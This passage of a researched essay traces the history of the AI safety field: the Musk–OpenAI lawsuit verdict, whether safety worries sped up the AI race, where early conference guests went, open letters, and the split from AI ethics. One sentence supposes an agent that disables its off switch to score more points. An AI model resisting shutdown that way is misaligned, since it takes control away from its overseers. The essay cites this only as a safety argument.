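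Musk also testified that Page refused to speak to him again after Musk recruited Sutskever, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*. The newspaper investigation reports that they fell out months earlier, soon after the party. The documents suggest that the quarrel partly explains Musk's determination and perhaps some of his funding. The idea for OpenAI came from Altman, whose first email mentions Google but not Page.

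On 18 May the nine jurors took about two hours to reject the suit unanimously. They found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) explains that they did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its non-profit purpose. According to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026), they concluded that he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day. Gulf News' *Case adds to recent legal setbacks and settlements for mega-billionaire* (2026) reported that the missed deadline defeated his two main claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

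The emails make the finding easy to understand. Altman sent Musk the terms of the planned for-profit company in August 2018, and in September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI.

The verdict therefore leaves open whether OpenAI kept to its purpose. In closing, Musk's side complained that OpenAI's leaders had failed to release their technology as open source or to put safety first, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Musk's "Yup" of January 2016 counts heavily against him on open source, since he had accepted that OpenAI would share less. He had a better case on safety, because Altman had promised him in writing both the second key and the bylaw on dangerous technology, but the jurors never had to decide what became of those promises.

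### Whether fear of the race made it faster

In April 2016 Musk asked Jensen Huang of Nvidia to sell OpenAI an early unit of a new supercomputer. He described OpenAI as a non-profit for developing safe AGI, "hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions". In July 2026 he said the plan may have had the opposite of its intended effect. He is a poor judge of this because he had just lost his lawsuit and owns a rival laboratory, xAI. But the suspicion is much older than the lawsuit, and many people without his interests share it.

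Beginning before OpenAI, people who worried about AI repeatedly helped to create well-funded competitors in the field. Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel in 2010, and Thiel became DeepMind's first major investor, with £1.4 million. Musk invested in DeepMind partly to keep an eye on the technology, after Hassabis told him that superintelligent machines might follow people to Mars. Fear of DeepMind under Google then helped to bring about OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI's commercial direction led Amodei and others to found Anthropic in 2021.

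Altman's reasoning of May 2015 fits this pattern because any laboratory can use it to argue that, if AI is coming anyway, the safest course is to build it first itself. Each new laboratory then gives the next one stronger evidence that AI is coming anyway.

The opposing case is that the race had begun without the people who worried about existential risk. In 2012 Baidu offered Hinton and two of his students, one of them Sutskever, $12 million to join the company. Hinton instead held an auction among Google, Microsoft, Baidu and, briefly, DeepMind, which Google won with a bid of $44 million. Google later bought DeepMind for $650 million. Facebook had also tried to buy it but refused the founders' conditions, and then built its own laboratory under LeCun. In 2017 Google researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. These companies wanted better products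 and didn't need a theory of existential risk to spend the money, so large laboratories would surely have formed even if nobody had read Bostrom.

Without OpenAI, other AI developers would probably have moved more slowly. In its first two years OpenAI was probably too small to matter much. It drove up some salaries and published useful research, but its income in 2016 was about 2% of what Google had paid for DeepMind. The clearest evidence of its effect is Google's response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. Google already had a comparable system, LaMDA, but had kept it from the public. After ChatGPT came out, Google rushed to release its own chatbot, Bard. The technology would have existed without OpenAI, but Google would probably have released it later and under less pressure.

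Concern about safety was only one reason for this speed. Altman was ambitious, the researchers wanted to work on general AI, and Microsoft wanted a return on its investment. Musk's involvement depended more directly on fear of AI. In November 2015 he wrote that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term existential threat, "then action should follow belief". Without that belief, OpenAI would have lacked its most famous backer, more than a quarter of its donations and much of its appeal to recruits, and it might never have lasted long enough to attract Microsoft.

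Concern about safety therefore probably sped up the race, though it did not start it. Nobody can say whether it did so by months or years, because that depends on what Google would have done without a rival. The founders had considered at least one other way to act on the same concern, the letter on regulation, which Altman decided in June 2015 to put off until the laboratory was running.

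## What the later field took over from these two years

OpenAI was the largest organisation to come out of 2014 and 2015, but most of what the later field inherited was less visible, including people who had met early, institutes and their donors, the habit of appealing to the public by open letter, and ways of publishing research outside universities. Several groups of researchers have since studied AI safety as a field. They describe the present field well, but AI has changed so much that it is hard to say how much of what they describe goes back to these two years.

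### Where the Puerto Rico guests went

According to the biographies that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published for its January 2015 conference, five of the guests were still doctoral students: Christiano, Krakovna, Steinhardt, Owain Evans and Nicholas Hay. At least four of them made their careers in AI safety. Several older guests later moved into influential posts.

| Guest | In January 2015 | Later |
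|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Research scientist at Google | Co-founder of OpenAI, then of Safe Superintelligence |
| Paul Christiano | Doctoral student at Berkeley | OpenAI, the Alignment Research Center, then the US government |
| Viktoriya Krakovna | Doctoral student at Harvard | Safety researcher at DeepMind |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Doctoral student at Stanford | Professor at Berkeley and co-founder of Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems |
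| Owain Evans | Doctoral student at MIT | Researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, then founder of the research group Truthful AI |
| János Kramár | Researcher and event organiser at FLI | Researcher at DeepMind |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Head of MIRI | Grantmaker at Open Philanthropy |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Co-founder of DeepMind | Head of Microsoft's AI division from 2024 |
| James Manyika | Director at the McKinsey Global Institute | Senior executive at Google |

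Christiano has probably had the furthest-reaching influence. His Alignment Research Center started the project that became METR, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face in 2026. Transformer's article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes him as head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The conference was only partly responsible for these careers. Christiano was already blogging about AI, and Hay's biography mentions a longstanding interest in systems that learn to share human values. FLI had invited students who were likely to work on the subject anyway. It probably helped them most by introducing them to employers and donors. People with settled careers changed less. The economist Ajay Agrawal and the neuroscientist Christof Koch, for example, stayed in their own fields.

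### Which organisations lasted

The two institutes that supplied most of the theory no longer do the work they did in 2015. Oxford's philosophy faculty froze the Future of Humanity Institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and later declined to renew its staff's contracts. The institute closed in April 2024, when public interest in its main subjects was higher than ever, so the closure reflected its relations with the university more than demand for its work.

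MIRI turned to policy in 2024 and now campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares argued for a halt in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

FLI, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and Russell's centre at Berkeley all survive. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave FLI cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, also gives far more to AI safety than it did in 2015. The publication Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, reports that Coefficient has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups preparing for very powerful AI. That is over 170 times what Open Philanthropy added to FLI's grants in 2015.

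### The open letter after 2015

In January 2017 FLI held a second conference at Asilomar, where AAAI's panel had met in 2009. The participants considered a draft list of principles for AI, and FLI kept the 23 that at least 90% of them supported. One was that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity, much as Bostrom had recommended in his book. Another was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety as they competed. Hassabis and Sutskever, who worked for rival laboratories, both signed. The list did not specify who would check whether anyone followed the principles.

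FLI's letter of March 2023 called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Companies could visibly comply or refuse. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio, Russell and Musk, who was then setting up his own AI company, xAI. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, and none of the three companies paused.

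Two months later, those same three heads signed a one-sentence statement by another organisation, the Center for AI Safety, as did Hinton and Bengio. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The 2015 letter had not mentioned extinction, so leading researchers and executives had clearly become more willing to use the word in public. But the statement required nothing of them. The two appeals of 2023 suggest that company leaders will endorse a very alarming description of the danger more readily than a six-month restriction on their work.

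In October 2025 FLI went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Hinton and Bengio signed that call too. By July 2026 employees at the AI companies had also adopted the method, issuing an open letter of their own.

It is hard to tell what the letters achieved. Britain held the first international summit on AI safety in November 2023, eight months after the call for a pause, but ChatGPT had come out a year before the summit and would have worried governments even without the letters. The clearest effect was on the debate, because the letters showed which well-known researchers were concerned and how far each was prepared to go.

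### How the field publishes and what it works on

In a 2024 study, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They examined the community's online forums, careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce one another, and that members who take jobs in companies, universities and government bring the community's ideas with them.

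Most of these activities already existed in some form by 2015. LessWrong had its reading group, 80,000 Hours gave careers advice, AI Impacts made forecasts and MIRI published technical reports. FLI also awarded its grants by competition, though for future work rather than finished results. Ahmed and her colleagues therefore describe practices that the field inherited. But most academic fields have career networks and prizes, and the study did not closely examine other communities, so it does not show how unusual this one is.

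More distinctively, many researchers post their findings on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, before or instead of submitting them to a conference. Transformer reports that one reason is that even a fast conference takes about three months, which is a long time for someone who expects superintelligence within a few years. It also reports that when David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual conferences, some answered that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Publishing this way saves time, but the people most likely to notice a shared mistake may never read the work. Researchers who work on language complain that newcomers from AI safety sometimes reinvent methods that already exist.

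The field's subject matter has changed more than its habits. A genealogy of AI safety published in July 2026 lists 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, such as the founding of organisations, grants, papers and laws. Work on foundations and strategy, which includes Bostrom's and MIRI's, accounts for 67% of events up to 2013 and 6% from 2024 onwards. Technical work on AI systems rises to about 60%. Researchers' share of events falls from 56% to 29%, while companies reach 26% and governments, absent at first, reach 24%.

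These percentages exaggerate the decline of the older work. The genealogy has only nine events for the years up to 2013, so 67% is six events. For the period from 2024 it has 82 events apart from grants, and 6% of those is about five. The number of foundational events therefore hardly fell, while the number of other events grew. The compiler also warns that the number of events reflects how much was collected, not how much happened, and that the searches for recent years were far more detailed than those for the early ones. The direction of the change is still believable because it fits what became of the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI.

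### How AI safety and AI ethics came apart

In research, "AI ethics" usually means the study of harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions nobody is accountable for. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often researchers in that field work with AI safety researchers. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to select the 6,442 that dealt with safety or ethics. They classed a paper as purely safety or purely ethics if it matched keywords from only one field's list. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 researchers with at least two papers.

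They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. This figure appears to exclude the 51% of authors in the network who had worked on a mixture of the two, because the separate figures of 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics give exactly 83.1% if the calculation leaves those authors out. Among the remaining authors, there were about 2.8 collaborations within safety and 2.1 within ethics for every one between the fields. If they had chosen partners regardless of field, only about half of their collaborations would have stayed within one field. The gap is therefore real, but half of the regular authors do not belong clearly to either field.

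Roytburg and Miller also call the links between the fields fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths from one to the other. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the authors' labels at random, so most of that dependence on a few people seems to come from how AI researchers collaborate in general. Only 16.9% of pairs with one author from each field were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% after shuffling, which is better evidence that the fields are separate.

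The data start in 2020, so they cannot show how the gap arose. The two fields developed at the same time, and the first workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning took place in December 2014, a few weeks before the Puerto Rico conference. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) trace AI ethics to older research on technology and society, and explain that it gained momentum when systems already in use caused harms that people could document. AI ethics therefore relied on evidence about particular people and institutions, whereas Bostrom and MIRI had to reason about machines that did not exist.

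Separate places to publish then kept AI ethics and AI safety apart. AI ethics got two conferences of its own in 2018. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,770 papers from those conferences with 1,780 on AI safety. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to safety, so they had to gather many of the safety papers from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. The two sets of papers had a good deal in common, including concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, but researchers in the two fields published in such different places that they seldom had to read each other's work.

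FLI's choices in 2015 probably contributed to the separation between AI safety and AI ethics. None of the five sessions was devoted to discrimination by algorithms, and none of the guests' biographies mentions it, although the guests included specialists in ethics and law such as James Moor, an early theorist of computer ethics, and David Vladeck, a former head of consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. Donors who cared mainly about existential risk then gave AI safety enough money to grow without allies in AI ethics.

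The documents of 2015 nevertheless allowed for a broader field. The open letter called for robust and beneficial AI, and a hiring program that discriminates is neither, so the letter covered it. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was equally broad in 2016, when it described its subject as unintended and harmful behaviour by real AI systems. They argue that researchers and institutes often accept this definition in principle but in practice use "AI safety" only for catastrophic risks from future systems.

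Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count as AI safety any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, so that people judge each project on its merits. This broader definition would bring specialists in bias and privacy into official discussions of AI safety, where the narrower usage tends to leave them out. It would not settle how to divide money between a harm that is certain and a much larger one that may never happen.

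The separation became a quarrel over that question. The 2023 pause letter cited a well-known paper on the harms of large language models by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and others. She and her co-authors replied that the letter distracted people from harms that companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study of how AI safety research treats race, quotes Tegmark's answer when an interviewer asked about such harms: "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter". Extinction would end those other issues, but this is a poor guide to priorities, because it would justify ignoring every other problem however unlikely extinction was.

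Silva's figures are also the best available test of whether AI safety grew at the expense of AI ethics. A language model sorted 69,290 papers from ten conferences by their titles and abstracts. Between 2020 and 2025, safety's share of papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4%, while the share on ethics stayed at around 5% to 7% and the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled. Research on present harms therefore kept growing, although it made up only 4.2% of papers at the technical conferences in 2025. The critics also worried about political attention and money, which these figures don't measure.

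Some of the people who shaped AI safety are now trying to bring the fields together. Russell heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose conference invites both. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 experts and interviewed 17, most of them recruited at the conference. Researchers with a technical background valued studies of human subjects less than the others did and worked across disciplines less often. People who attend such a conference are presumably more open to the other side than most, so the difference may be greater in the wider field.

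### The charge of descent from eugenics

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think the problem is more fundamental than separate conferences. In a 2024 paper, they argued that much of AI safety descends from a bundle of related ideologies they call TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism (an early, optimistic form of transhumanism), singularitarianism, cosmism (which looks to humanity's future in space), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority).

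As Silva summarises the argument, these movements took over the early eugenicists' belief that intelligence is a quantity for ranking people, and want to create a mind that ranks above everyone. They promise paradise if this goes well and warn of extinction if it goes badly. Gebru and Torres believe that the fear of extinction drives followers to try to build the machine first.

Some evidence supports the lineage. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society. In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom discussed "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children, though he thought other developments would make the question irrelevant long before it mattered. Several founders of the early institutes were open transhumanists. The founding of OpenAI also fits the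 last part of the argument.

The most important reply is that an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" and also developed the statistics of correlation, which researchers now use to detect racial discrimination. Likewise, an agent that scores more points by disabling its off switch has a reason to disable it, whatever the people who calculated this believed about human intelligence. Anyone who thinks the argument is wrong has to find the mistake in it, as Davis and Brooks had tried to do.

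The worry about losing control of machines also has sources other than longtermism and effective altruism. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* starts with Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who warned in 1960 that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people. Turing had expected much the same in 1951.

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, writing for a transhumanist institute in 2023, objected that the bundle joins movements whose beliefs contradict one another. They are partly right, because it groups people who want superintelligence as soon as possible with MIRI, which wants to stop it, and with effective altruists who spend their money on bed nets. Gebru and Torres can reply that movements may share members, donors and assumptions while disagreeing about policy.

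A community's origin can still help explain which dangers it looked for. Silva found that only 8 of 2,182 papers on safety mentioned race in their abstracts, and none named Black communities. Part of this result comes from the method, which generally classed social bias as ethics. But Silva also checked the wording of abstracts regardless of their class, and only 3 of the 254 papers that focused on race described racial harm as a safety issue.

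A preoccupation with extinction cannot be the whole reason for this. By Silva's count, only 28 of the safety papers, or 1.3%, dealt with scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or the control of untrustworthy systems. The count probably understates how much of the work was motivated by fear of catastrophe, because someone may study the inner workings of a neural network for that reason without mentioning it. Even so, most of the safety papers were about technical properties of AI models and rarely discussed any particular group of people.

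### Whether progress in AI would have been enough

A simpler explanation is that the events of 2014 and 2015 hardly mattered. On this view, deep learning made AI powerful, ChatGPT brought it to wide public attention, and people would then have started to study its dangers even without the Puerto Rico meeting.

The timing supports this, because the steepest rise in safety research came after ChatGPT, eight or more years after the conference. Silva counted 34 papers on safety in 2020, 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. Applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, grew about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. The British and American governments founded their safety institutes in 2023. Companies would have paid for some of the research anyway, because customers do not want a chatbot that ignores instructions or helps people commit crimes.

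But ChatGPT was itself partly a result of the events of 2014 and 2015. OpenAI grew out of them, and it trained ChatGPT with a version of the human feedback method that Christiano and his colleagues had developed as safety research. The field also had experienced people ready when governments and companies suddenly wanted them. For example, the team that became METR tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before the model's release in March 2023. If the field had started only after ChatGPT, it would have had to find such people first, and it would probably have reached a similar size a few years later.

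AI ethics developed in response to the same progress and in the same years as AI safety, but the two fields turned out very differently. Progress alone therefore cannot explain the differences between them, although it can explain why both grew.

The clearest difference is that donors close to effective altruism funded alignment research during the years when government agencies showed little interest in it. They did so because they had accepted an argument about existential risk well before the technology made it seem urgent. This difference is now shrinking. The genealogy of July 2026 records about $159 million for Britain's AI safety institute and related programmes, almost as much as the $177 million it lists in individual grants by Open Philanthropy. The British figure includes announced budgets as well as money already spent, so the two are only roughly comparable.

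The field's vocabulary is also easy to trace. A small number of people around MIRI and Berkeley established "alignment" and "corrigibility" as the names of research topics. Engineers without that history might well have spoken of reliability or control instead. The terms influenced which researchers recognised one another's work as part of the same subject.

The field's location is weaker evidence of the early community's influence. Transformer describes a field concentrated in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, where researchers often share friends and homes as well as offices. MIRI was already in the Bay Area, but OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind are also in these two places, and safety researchers would have moved near them anyway. The early community explains the close personal ties better than it explains the choice of cities.

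The focus on extinction is the hardest feature to judge. Some researchers would surely have come to fear the loss of control on their own, as Turing and Wiener had. But without Bostrom's book and the donors who took it seriously, they would have had to compete with people who worried more about jobs, propaganda or weapons, and the heads of the leading companies would have been much less likely to issue a joint statement about extinction within six months of ChatGPT's release. The idea now influences company policy more than published research. Silva notes that AI companies' safety frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, which very few papers at the leading conferences study directly.
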